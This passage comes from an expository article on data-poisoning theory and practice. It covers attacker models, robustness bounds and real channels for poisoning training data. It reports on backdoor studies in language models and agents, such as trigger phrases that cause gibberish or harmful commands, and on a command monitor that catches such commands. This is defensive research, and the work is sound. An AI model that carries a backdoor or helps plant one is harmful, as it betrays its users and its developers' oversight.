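They have two kinds of evidence that none exists, even against Huber's attacker, who is weaker still. First, they prove it for low-degree algorithms, a large class that bases its decisions on low-degree polynomials in the data. Second, Brennan and Bresler had shown that a faster test would give a faster way to solve the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of k nodes, all linked to each other, hidden in a random network of N nodes. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and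 recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026), decades of work have produced no polynomial-time algorithm for this when k is much smaller than √N.

Neither kind of evidence is a proof that covers all fast algorithms. But if the conjecture holds, a developer who needs a fast test for the setting in the last row of the table has to collect about 100 million points whether or not the attacker can see them.

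### Counting the values in use

Blanc and Valiant give an example for erasure in which even a simple, fast algorithm needs less data when the attacker is blind. The distribution is uniform over an unknown subset of M possible values, and the learner must estimate the subset's size to within a constant factor. The attacker may erase half the data. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner needs about √M points if the attacker is blind and about M if the attacker has full view.

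Let M be a trillion, and suppose the learner has to tell whether the data uses all trillion values or only some unknown 10 billion of them. It can do this by counting repeated values. A million draws contain about 50 matching pairs on average if the data uses 10 billion values, and about 0.5 if it uses all trillion.

A blind attacker can't hide this difference. If it erases half the distribution, the draws fall on half as many values, which doubles the number of matching pairs. It can't make matches rarer, because that would require more values than the clean distribution has.

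A full-view attacker can erase the repeats. If the developer collects two million points and only 10 billion values are in use, there are about 200 matching pairs. The attacker deletes one point from each pair, then deletes others at random until a million remain. The learner receives a million different values, the same kind of data it would receive if all trillion values were in use and the attacker erased the few repeats. Since the learner has no information about which 10 billion values are in use, it can't distinguish the two cases.

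This attack works until the learner receives about 8 billion points. By then the developer has collected 16 billion, fewer than half of which can be distinct, so the attacker no longer has the budget to remove every repeat.

### How the gaps fit the equivalence theorem

None of this contradicts the theorem that blind and full-view attackers are equivalent, because the theorem lets the developer change the algorithm and collect polynomially more data. The Lasso result allows neither. For the other tasks, the question is how many points the developer needs against a full-view attacker if n are enough against a blind one:

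| Task | Points needed against a full-view attacker |
|---|---|
| Estimating a Gaussian mean | About n |
| Testing for a shift, with α and η both near 1/√d | About n^(4/3) |
| Estimating the number of values under erasure | About n² |
| Any task, using subsampling | At most about n⁴, times a factor that depends on the kind of change |

Canonne and colleagues note that other estimation problems, such as linear regression, also seem to have no gap. The last row doesn't cover the class that can't be learned with any amount of data when the attacker sees all the data and adds points, because that class's data points can take infinitely many values.

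The counting example shows how subsampling closes a gap. Suppose the developer collects a trillion points but counts matches only in a random million of them. If 10 billion values are in use, each appears about 100 times in the full dataset. Whichever half the attacker erases, a random million of the remaining points still contains about 50 matching pairs or more. If all trillion values are in use, the attacker can't raise the average number of matching pairs above about two. The learner can therefore tell the two cases apart again, but the developer must collect n² points (a trillion) to use n (a million).

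### Does keeping training data secret protect a model?

Deng and colleagues conclude that keeping data secret can help defend against poisoning. They point out that developers often see privacy as a burden, and that protection from poisoning would give them a self-interested reason to keep data private. Canonne and colleagues also call secrecy "a potential (partial) defense", but Blanc and Valiant conclude from their theorem that private data gives little more robustness than public data.

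They disagree mainly about what counts as a small difference. Blanc and Valiant treat a polynomial increase in data as acceptable, which is reasonable when comparing what is possible in principle, but it can be a large loss for a developer who already has all the data there is. At the rates in the table, a million points that the attacker can see are about as useful as 32,000 it can't see for testing a mean in the hardest case, and only about 1,000 for counting values.

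Keeping the data secret from an attacker has been shown to help only in some problems. It doesn't help when estimating a Gaussian mean, and it probably doesn't help fast tests of one. The Lasso and counting examples show that it can help a great deal, but nobody has proved a comparable benefit for training a large neural network. A guarantee that holds only against blind attackers no longer applies once the attacker has seen the data, although the gene experiments suggest that a partial leak may do little harm when the data is noisy.

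A guarantee against full-view attackers doesn't have this weakness. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* assumes an attacker who knows the training data, the model's design and its parameters at every step of training. Differential privacy also protects against poisoning, and this protection doesn't depend on secrecy. Deng and colleagues stress that its guarantees hold even if the attacker chose the entire training set.

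A developer who can collect enough data is therefore better off subsampling than relying on secrecy. Subsampling also needs a secret, because an attacker who knew which points the developer would draw could use its whole budget on them. But the developer can make that random choice after the attacker has finished, so it cannot leak beforehand.

Sometimes even the random choice can be public. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who sees both the training data and the test example it wants the learner to get wrong. Suppose the learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and has to predict one more, and the attacker may change 1% of the tosses. If the learner predicts whichever side came up more often, the attacker can usually reverse the majority, and the prediction is wrong about 98% of the time instead of 50%.

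The learner can instead predict heads with a probability that rises steadily from 0, when 40% of the tosses are heads, to 1, when 60% are. Changing 1% of the tosses moves this probability by only five percentage points, so the prediction is wrong about 55% of the time. The learner draws a random number between 0 and 1 and predicts heads if the number is below the probability. An attacker who sees the number before changing the tosses gains nothing, because it can still change the prediction only when the number is within five percentage points of the probability.

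Chornomaz and colleagues prove that this works in general for problems with two labels. Whenever a learner achieves a guarantee with hidden random choices, another learner can match it with public ones, as long as the data distribution doesn't depend on those choices.

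## When the attacker chooses which examples to corrupt: malicious and nasty noise

A nasty attacker sees the data and chooses which examples to corrupt, while under malicious noise those examples are picked at random. In the earlier spam example, only the nasty attacker could reliably replace all four emails that showed a new kind of fraud.

A learner that withstands nasty noise also withstands malicious noise at the same rate, because a nasty attacker can imitate a malicious one. Blanc, Huang and colleagues ask whether, conversely, an efficient learner that withstands nasty noise exists whenever one exists that withstands malicious noise.

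### Learners with unlimited time

The question is only interesting for efficient learners. Suppose some rule in a known class labels every clean example correctly. With unlimited time, a learner can check every rule in the class and pick the one that disagrees with the fewest training examples.

Under malicious noise with η = 0.1, the attacker supplies about 100 of 1,000 examples. The true rule disagrees with at most those 100, so the chosen rule also disagrees with at most 100. At worst, the examples it disagrees with are all clean, and it is wrong on 100 of the 900 clean examples, or 11.1%. In general, the error is at most about η/(1 − η).

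Under nasty noise, the chosen rule again disagrees with at most 100 of the examples the learner sees. It may also be wrong on the 100 clean examples that the attacker replaced. It is therefore wrong on at most 200 of the original 1,000, so its error is at most about 2η.

A learner that gives one fixed answer for each input can't guarantee a lower error. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains the limit for malicious noise. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced nasty noise and proved the limit of 2η. Suppose two rules differ on a single input that makes up 20% of the data. A nasty attacker can relabel half of its occurrences, or 10% of the data, so the learner sees both labels equally often whichever rule is true. Either answer could then be wrong on 20% of the data.

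A learner that answers at random on that input is wrong only half the time, which cuts the error to 10%. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, worked out how much random answers help in general. These are the best possible errors for η = 0.1:

| Learner's answers | Malicious noise | Nasty noise, any input distribution | Nasty noise, known input distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 11.1% | 20% | 20% |
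| Random | 5.6% | 15% | 10% |

With unlimited time, then, the best possible error less than triples when the attacker can choose which examples to corrupt. But checking every rule is rarely practical. For example, if a spam filter marks an email as spam when it contains every word on a list, 100 candidate words give about 10³⁰ possible lists. Diochnos gives rules of this form as a case where finding the best fit to noisy data is computationally hard. Blanc, Huang and colleagues therefore consider only learners whose running time grows polynomially with the size of each example.

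### When the learner must work for every input distribution

A learner may have to work whatever distribution the inputs follow. In that case, Blanc, Huang and colleagues prove that protection against malicious noise carries over to nasty noise at the same rate. If the original learner has error ε under malicious noise, the new one has error of about

ε(1 − η) + η

under nasty noise.

Removing clean examples has the same effect as changing the input distribution. Suppose a nasty attacker removes every example of the new fraud. The remaining clean emails are a random sample from a distribution without that fraud, and the learner must work on that distribution too. On the real distribution, it has error ε on the kinds of email that remained and may be wrong on all those the attacker removed. The removed emails make up at most a share η of the total, which gives the formula.

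The full proof passes through several attackers:

1. **From malicious noise to Huber's model.** A malicious attacker can imitate Huber's by drawing from a fixed distribution whenever chance lets it corrupt an example. The learner therefore withstands Huber's attacker.
2. **From Huber's model to blind replacement.** A blind replacement attacker removes part of the clean distribution and adds something else. By the argument above, the learner withstands the removal, and it already withstands the addition.
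3. **From blind to full-view replacement.** The developer collects m examples and trains on a random n of them, as in Blanc and Valiant's theorem.
4. **From a fixed budget to a random quota.** A nasty attacker's quota sometimes exceeds ηm, but the learner rarely draws any of the extra corruptions if m is much larger than n².

Because of the third step, the conversion needs a very large number of emails. For a filter that trains on 100 emails, each described by 1,000 yes-or-no features, the conversion needs about 5 × 10¹⁷ emails to keep the added failure probability to 0.1, even before counting constant factors.

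The increase in error is the smallest possible for a general conversion. At η = 0.1, the formula turns the best error for fixed answers under malicious noise, 11.1%, into 20%, which is the best under nasty noise. Blanc points out that a conversion with a smaller increase would therefore beat a proven limit. For random answers, the formula turns the best error from 5.6% into 15%.

The theorem also extends earlier results on malicious noise to nasty noise. One such result concerns boosting, which turns a learner slightly better than guessing into an accurate one by training it repeatedly on reweighted data. In 2003, Servedio showed that a version of boosting works under malicious noise if the original learner does. The new theorem implies that accurate learning is then also possible under nasty noise, although the tolerable noise rate shrinks in proportion to the target error.

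### A hidden key

The second step of the proof fails if the learner only has to work for one known input distribution. Removing examples leaves a different distribution, for which the learner has no guarantee.

Blanc, Huang and colleagues show that an efficient learner's guarantee against malicious noise does not always carry over to nasty noise, even at a much lower noise rate. Their result assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Much of cryptography relies on the same assumption. For any ratio r, there is a class of rules that an efficient learner can learn accurately under malicious noise at some rate η, but on which no efficient learner can reach even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

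Every rule in the class contains a hidden key, and its inputs fall into two parts:

- **The key part** consists of many blocks of equal size. All the inputs in a block have the same label, +1 or −1, which gives one bit of a codeword.
- **The value part** has labels that a pseudorandom function computes from the input and a secret key. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell these labels from coin tosses.

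The secret key depends on the codeword and a short seed. A learner that recovers the codeword can try every seed, find the key and predict all the labels in the value part.

Almost all bits in every codeword are +1. A nasty attacker can therefore find the training examples from the few −1 blocks and relabel them. Every block then shows +1 whatever the codeword was, so the learner learns nothing about the key and can only guess in the value part.

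A malicious attacker can't do this, because it can't change most of the examples in the −1 blocks. The learner knows the input distribution, so it knows how many clean examples to expect in each block, say about 100. If the attacker puts 100 examples with the wrong label in a block, the learner can't tell which label is right, but it can see that both are common and mark the bit as missing. It doesn't read a bit wrongly, because the correct label always appears about 100 times.

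The code is redundant enough that the learner can recover a short list of candidate codewords even when many bits are missing. The learner then tests each candidate on the value part and keeps the one that fits best.

The gap arises because the nasty attacker needs to change only the rare −1 blocks, while the malicious attacker needs to plant a whole block of examples for each bit it hides. Suppose the key part contains half the inputs, and at most one bit in 65,536 is −1. The nasty attacker then needs to change fewer than one example in 65,536. By the formulas in the proof, the learner withstands malicious noise at a rate of about one in 7,500, nearly nine times as high. Under the nasty attack, a learner can still answer +1 throughout the key part and guess elsewhere, so it is right about 75% of the time. A smaller key part lowers that accuracy to 51%, but then the −1 bits must be even rarer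 to give the same ratio between the two noise rates.

The ratio grows only with the logarithm of one over the nasty noise rate. With the same settings, a ratio of 100 requires a nasty noise rate of about one in 10⁶⁰. The theorem proves that no fixed ratio works for every class, but this construction produces very large ratios only at noise rates far below any that would matter in a real dataset.

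The example doesn't contradict the result for learners that must work for every input distribution, because no efficient learner can learn this class under every distribution. If all the inputs came from the value part, even clean data would contain no information about the codeword. In an interview with Columbia University's *Voices of CS*, Huang calls the constructed function "unnatural" and says that nasty noise may not be much harder than malicious noise for natural functions.

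### Learners that ignore contradictions

In the hidden-key example, contradictory labels help the learner because they show where the attacker has interfered. Many learners don't use this evidence. Blanc, Huang and colleagues say that a learner ignores contradictions if adding an input to the data twice, once with each label, doesn't change its output.

For instance, a learner may use only averages of g(x) × y, where g is a function of the input x and the label y is +1 or −1. The two contradictory examples contribute g(x) and −g(x), which cancel.

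For learners that ignore contradictory examples, protection against malicious noise carries over to nasty noise even when the input distribution is fixed, but only at just under half the noise rate. For example, if such a learner withstands 10% malicious noise, an efficient learner can withstand 4.9% nasty noise on the same distribution with almost the same error.

The rate halves because a malicious attacker must plant two examples to imitate one replacement. Suppose a nasty attacker replaces a clean email labelled "spam" with a different email. A malicious attacker can plant a copy of the clean email labelled "not spam", which cancels the original, and then plant the replacement.

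To do this, the malicious attacker must see the whole clean sample, so the developer first uses subsampling to protect the learner from strong malicious noise. The nasty rate must be slightly below half the malicious rate because both attackers' quotas vary by chance. With enough data, the nasty attacker's quota then almost never exceeds half the malicious attacker's.

No general conversion can do better than half if one-way functions exist. The proof uses another class with a key part and a value part, but its codewords are no longer almost all +1s. Suppose 1,100 of 100,000 training examples are in the key part. A nasty attacker at a rate of 0.6% can change about 600 examples. It turns 550 of the key examples into contradictory copies of the other 550, so the key part no longer contains any information about the key. No efficient learner can then be right more than about 50.6% of the time.

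A malicious attacker at a rate of 1% can plant about 1,000 examples, too few to cancel all of the about 1,090 clean key examples that remain. But if a learner reads each bit by majority vote, the attacker can still defeat it by concentrating on certain blocks. In a block with 100 clean examples, 101 planted examples with the wrong label win the vote.

The learner avoids this by reading each bit at random, with odds that depend on how many examples are left. A single leftover example barely moves the odds from 50–50, and the attacker has to plant 200 examples to guarantee a wrong bit. With 1,000 planted examples against 1,090 clean ones, at most about 46% of the bits are wrong on average. The code can still produce a short list of possible keys with that many errors.

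A learner that ignores contradictions can withstand less malicious noise than one that uses them, as the hidden-key example shows. Blanc, Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is true for any natural class of rules.

### Why repeating and testing fails

These conversions use subsampling, which needs an enormous amount of data to keep failures very rare, so Blanc, Huang and colleagues needed a way to do that with less data.

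On clean data, a developer can run the learner on several separate samples, test the resulting predictors on fresh examples and keep the best one. If the learner fails 10% of the time, the chance that ten runs all fail is one in 10 billion.

This also works under malicious noise. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes how Kearns and Li used it to give any efficient learner some protection. Suppose a learner needs 1,000 clean examples and the noise rate is 0.69%. Only about one in 1,000 samples of that size is clean, but 5,000 samples include at least one clean one more than 99% of the time. The developer can train a predictor on each sample, then test the predictors on a fresh sample to find an accurate one. A malicious attacker can't tailor its earlier corruptions to this test, because it must choose them before the test examples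 arrive.

A nasty attacker sees the test examples in advance and can put information about them into the training data. Blanc, Huang and colleagues give an example in which the true rule labels every input +1 or every input −1. The clean inputs are numbers from a range 100 times as large as the dataset. The learner works out the correct label by majority vote and then does one of two things:

- 90% of the time, it gives the correct label to every input.
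- 10% of the time, it looks in its data for a special input that contains a list of numbers. It gives the correct label to the numbers on the list and the wrong label to all others.

Clean data never contains such a list, but the attacker can plant copies of one that includes every number in the dataset. A bad predictor then gets every test example right, although it is wrong on at least 99% of new inputs. Since good and bad predictors all have perfect test scores, the developer picks a bad one about 10% of the time, no matter how many times the learner runs.

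The conversion for learners that must work for every input distribution still extends Kearns and Li's protection to nasty noise. It uses subsampling, so the attacker can't predict which examples will serve as the test.

### Averaging instead of testing

To make failures rare without such large amounts of data, Blanc, Huang and colleagues leave out the test. The developer shuffles the data, splits it into k groups and trains a predictor on each. For each new input, the final predictor gives the answer of one of these k predictors, chosen at random, so its error is the average of their errors. In the example, about 10% of the predictors are bad, so the final error is almost always close to 10%, whereas with testing it was at least 99% about a tenth of the time.

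The attacker sees all the groups at once, so the errors in different groups may depend on each other. The proof shows that the attacker still cannot concentrate its damage on a few rare datasets and ruin most of the groups in them, because an attacker that could do this could also defeat the original learner.

Suppose there are 26,000 groups, and in one dataset in a million the attacker can push their average error more than five percentage points above the original learner's guaranteed average error. Even in those rare datasets, the distribution of a randomly chosen group before the attack is within total variation distance 0.02 of that of an ordinary clean sample, and the number of corruptions in the group is just as close to its usual distribution. An attacker facing only one group could therefore imitate these corruptions and push the original learner's average error above its guarantee,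 which is impossible.

The number of groups grows only with the logarithm of one over the failure probability. Reducing that probability from one in a million to one in a trillion roughly doubles the number of groups, from about 26,000 to 51,000.

Averaging turns the learner's failures into extra error, whereas testing on clean data removes them. If a learner usually has 12% error but fails completely 1% of the time, averaging gives an error of up to about 13%, plus the chosen margin. A developer can therefore use subsampling to make failures fairly rare, then use averaging to turn the remaining ones into a small, predictable loss of accuracy.

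## Which attacker fits real training data

How much of this theory a developer needs depends on how it gets its training data. A stranger who comments on websites, the new owner of an expired domain and an employee with access to the dataset can all poison a model, but they differ in what they can change and see.

### Text planted before a web crawl

Language models learn mostly from text that programs called crawlers copy from the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker that posts comments on other people's websites without knowing which pages a crawler will collect. The attacker can't see the training set, but it can test its text on filtering software that some developers publish.

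Most of these comments would never reach a model. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 crawled pages and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then simulated the rest of the process without posting anything on real sites. About 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

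0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

An attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. If each attempt succeeded independently, the number that got through would vary by about 16 either way. Independent random successes like these are close to Huber's model.

Whether the attacker adds or replaces data depends on whether we count documents or tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads). A comment adds tokens without removing any, but it replaces the existing document with a longer version. The choice of unit also changes η. An attacker who tried every page could reach about 0.13% of documents, twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, an open training set. But the planted comments average under 40 words, so their share of the text would be much smaller.

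These figures come from one developer's filters, and other filters may be stricter or looser. The 3.4% may also be too high, because some sites block automated posting in ways that a crawled page doesn't show.

### Changed content behind published links

Some image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a domain name on the list expires, its next owner can serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of ten datasets.

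This attacker can read the whole list and download the other images before deciding what to buy, so it sees all the data. But it can't alter captions, add entries or change images on domains that aren't for sale. In Blanc and Valiant's framework, those changes have infinite cost. Which domains lapse is largely random, like the choice of corrupted points in strong malicious noise. But one domain can hold many related images, so a guarantee that assumes independently chosen points doesn't apply.

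Carlini and colleagues also studied datasets built from periodic copies of Wikipedia. Editors revert vandalism within minutes on average, but the copying process goes through articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can time a malicious edit to appear shortly before an article is copied. The edit then stays in the copy even after editors remove it from the site.

The paper recommends defences that weaken the attacker without changing the learning algorithm. For lists of image links, a maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of each image, so that users can discard any image that doesn't match. The new owner of a domain can then remove images but not replace them, which turns a replacement attacker into an erasure-only one. For Wikipedia, copying articles in random order makes it a matter of chance which malicious edits get in.

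Six of the ten datasets now include the recommended integrity checks. However, these checks also reject images that a website has only resized or re-encoded.

### Contributors, insiders and removals

Companies often use outside contractors to supply examples for fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behavior. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* names contractors as a possible route for attackers, though researchers have studied this route less than attacks through the public web. A dishonest contractor knows its own examples and perhaps the instructions that everyone received, but not what other contractors submitted. The same is true of someone who contributes to privately pooled data.

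The fixed-batch model fits both, because these attackers can coordinate their examples with each other but not with the rest of the data. The model also assumes that the honest examples they withhold are a random selection. If one contractor supplies all the examples in a rare language, withholding them is selective erasure.

An employee who can read and edit the finished dataset is a full-view replacement attacker. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most research assumes an outsider who poisons at most 5% of the data, while a malicious model builder can poison most or all of it. In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker trains and publishes the model. A robust learning algorithm doesn't help in that case because the attacker wouldn't use it.

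People who remove data from a training set are usually honest. Graf and colleagues note that many sites keep crawlers out through robots.txt files, technical blocks or legal agreements, which affects which pages crawlers see. Site owners who opt out, like people who make deletion requests, remove only their own pages. But if most sites of one kind opt out, the remaining data looks as if a blind attacker had removed that kind of site by rule. A takedown after publication is different because the person requesting it may have seen the dataset. If the takedown system accepts false claims, an attacker can also remove other people's pages.

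| Channel | Kind of change | Limit on the budget | Who picks the points | Knowledge of the sample | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments before a crawl | Adding text | Effort and filters | Chance, among the pages tried | None | Huber's contamination |
| Lapsed domains | Replacing images only | Money and domains for sale | Attacker, among lapsed domains | All of it | Strong contamination with some changes forbidden |
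| Edits before a snapshot | Replacing text | Time until an editor reverts | Attacker | All that is public | Strong contamination with some changes forbidden |
| Contractors, pooled data | Adding, in effect | Share of contributions | Fixed by who contributes | Own records | Fixed batch |
| Insiders | Any | Access, up to all the data | Attacker | All of it | Strong contamination |
| Opt-outs, takedowns | Erasing | Usually own pages | Page owner | None before a crawl, perhaps all after publication | Blind or full-view erasure |

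### The 250-document experiments

Before 2025, experiments on poisoning language models usually assumed the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens. Anthropic calls this assumption unrealistic because the attacker would need more poison as the training data grows.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published experiments that fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

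The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by the increase in perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. Text was noticeably worse at an increase of 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents weren't enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

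The same pattern appeared with a different backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference to the attack's success in fine-tuning.

In the from-scratch experiments, the poisoned documents didn't depend on the clean ones and appeared at random positions, so an attacker who couldn't see the data could have carried out the same attack.

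Graf and colleagues use the figure of 250 to judge how many web pages an attacker would need. But the documents in the experiments behind that figure averaged 1,680 tokens, and the planted comments average under 40 words, so 250 comments contain far less poisoned text than 250 of those documents. The 190,000 attempts may therefore not be enough.

### More difficult backdoors

The 2025 experiments didn't test whether the backdoors survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into a safe assistant, or whether more complex behavior requires more poisoned data. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Several teams studied these questions in 2026.

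Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned an agent model, which carries out tasks by running commands. The backdoor added a harmful command when the trigger was present. In 161 runs, the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples therefore mattered more than their share of the data, as in the 2025 work, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

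The clean examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 rarely misbehaved without the trigger, compared with only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) poisons the pretraining data, the general text that a model learns from first. The attacker can only insert documents and doesn't know the model's design, the clean data or the later training, so it knows less than the blind attacker defined earlier.

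At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, the backdoor survived clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command about half the time when a request contained the more effective of two triggers. It ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests with that trigger and 10.5% of requests with the other. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks, so a developer testing for general ability wouldn't have noticed the backdoor.

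With 250 documents, however, the attack failed in all five runs, which covered all three model sizes. The near-constant count of 250 therefore doesn't extend to this behavior, and it's unclear whether some larger constant does. With 50,000 documents and the weaker trigger, 0.6% of requests succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on the smallest model, 20.8% on the middle one and 0.8% on the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and results varied a lot between runs, so these figures don't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters more.

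Larger models were more vulnerable in the main experiments by Hu and colleagues. Graf and colleagues found the opposite after clean fine-tuning, using poison that made a model favour one company over another. Poisoning 0.1% of tokens shifted the preferences of a 1.3-billion-parameter model by 19 percentage points, and fine-tuning reduced the shift to 2.6 points. In a 65-million-parameter model, the shift fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. Clean fine-tuning may remove one kind of poisoning and leave another intact, so a developer can't rely on it.

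### Why a small average error doesn't rule out a backdoor

Robust statistics usually fixes the fraction η and bounds the overall error. For a classifier h and a true rule f, that error is the probability that h(x) and f(x) differ when x is drawn from the clean distribution D. Let T be the set of inputs that contain a trigger, and let D(T) be the probability that a clean input contains it. Misclassifying every input in T adds at most D(T) to the error. If clean inputs never contain the trigger, D(T) is zero, and a classifier with zero overall error can still have a backdoor.

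Suppose a guarantee limits the error to 2η. If η is 0.00016%, as for the largest model above, the limit is about three errors in a million. The limit falls as the dataset grows and η shrinks, but in the experiments the backdoor worked about as well in large datasets as in small ones. These results are compatible because the guarantee applies to inputs drawn from D, while the attacker chooses the triggered inputs.

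Overall damage does depend on the fraction of training data that is poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse language models predict clean text as this fraction, ε, rises. The relative increase in perplexity was close to C × εᵃ, where C and a depend on the model and how long it trains. They prove that a would be 2 under standard smoothness conditions, so cutting the poison to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth, but the exponents they measured weren't whole numbers.

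To explain this, Halder and colleagues analyse a regression in which rare examples carry much of the information, so limiting extreme values removes both poison and useful data. For one such distribution with tail parameter 4, the exponent relating damage to the poisoned fraction is 2/3 if the number of variables grows with the data and 3/2 if data is plentiful. Cutting the poisoned fraction to a tenth divides the damage by about 5 in the first case and 32 in the second. In both cases, the damage disappears as the poisoned fraction goes to zero.

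*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) uses a simple model to analyze how poisoning affects accuracy on clean data and when the backdoor succeeds. The data has two classes, and the attacker shifts a share π of one class in a chosen direction and relabels those examples. Accuracy on clean data changes by an amount of order π², so poisoning a thousandth of the class changes it by about a millionth. The backdoor can still succeed if the shift is large enough. If π is 100 times smaller, the shift must be ten times as large for a linear classifier, but only about three times as large for one that learns its own features.

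This shows how a backdoor can go unnoticed when average accuracy is good, but it doesn't explain why the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays constant as the dataset grows. In the model, success depends on the poisoned share of the data and the size of the shift, so an attacker who keeps the same trigger needs to poison the same share of a larger dataset.

A guarantee against backdoors has to cover the triggered input itself, as a certificate for that input does. It also has to state the attacker's budget as either a count of poisoned items or a fraction of the data, depending on the attacker. A count fits better for someone who posts comments or buys domains, because each item takes effort or money. If three of 100 equally busy contractors are dishonest, a fraction fits better, because they supply 3% of the data however large it grows.

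### The NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on AI. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities, access and knowledge. In a presentation, Vassilev lists four capabilities: control over the training set, control over the model, control over the source code, and query access to the model.

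Every attacker in the table of eleven models has the first of these capabilities. To know which theorem applies, a developer must still specify whether the attacker can add, erase or replace data, how much it can change, and whether it acts before or after seeing the sample. The taxonomy's categories are meant to organise attacks and defences, and they can be specified in more detail.

The taxonomy covers some things that the mathematical models leave out. It separates poisoning by goal, such as targeted and backdoor attacks, while a bound on average error doesn't distinguish between goals. It also has a category for model poisoning, including through the supply chain, which fits the publisher in *SilentCall* better than any model of corrupted data.

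In clean-label poisoning, one of its categories, the attacker changes inputs but not labels, which is the reverse of relabelling. Similarly, the owner of a lapsed domain controls images but not captions.

### Planning for the worst attacker or the likeliest

A developer who plans for a full-view replacement attacker doesn't have to guess what the attacker knows. The guarantee covers every weaker attacker with the same budget, including several working together if their combined budget stays within that limit. Attackers can also learn more over time. Someone who was blind during the crawl may have full view once the developer publishes the dataset, and can then use lapsed links to attack anyone who downloads it.

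The protection can greatly reduce capability. Suppose a developer wants a vote among separately trained models to survive 250 inserted documents. Even if the models would all agree without the attack, the vote needs at least 501 of them. If they split 260 billion tokens evenly, each gets about 520 million, which at 20 tokens per parameter is enough for a model with 26 million parameters. A single model trained on all the data could have 13 billion. The small models would be much less capable, and a vote doesn't restore abilities that none of them has. A tighter certificate might need fewer models.

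Protection is difficult even in simple problems. The best possible error can nearly double when the attacker, rather than chance, picks which examples are corrupted. Subsampling can guard against an attacker who sees the full dataset, but it may need far more data than a developer could collect.

Planning for the most likely attacker can give a useful guarantee even when no guarantee is possible against the worst one. For example, the worst insider controls all the data, and no algorithm can withstand that. But the developer may misjudge which attacker is likely. A guarantee against poisoned comments on web pages doesn't cover a dishonest employee, and a defence that withstands 250 poisoned documents may fail at 500.

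NIST doesn't settle the choice. Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation on how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. In a presentation, Vassilev says organisations have to accept trade-offs between accuracy and robustness and set their own priorities.

A developer can also limit what an attacker can do. Hashes, randomly timed snapshots and restrictions on who can edit the data take away particular abilities, and are often easier to use than a learning algorithm that withstands those abilities. It makes sense to leave them out of the threat model only after checking that the controls work. Assuming that an attacker won't see the data is riskier, because a developer may not notice a leak and can't undo one.

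Some defenses work after training. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor that inspects an agent's commands before they run. It caught every harmful command, wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones and added about half a second per command on average. The test used only one harmful command, repeated, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would catch others. But a monitor doesn't depend on how the poison got in, so it can also help against a publisher who controlled all the training data.
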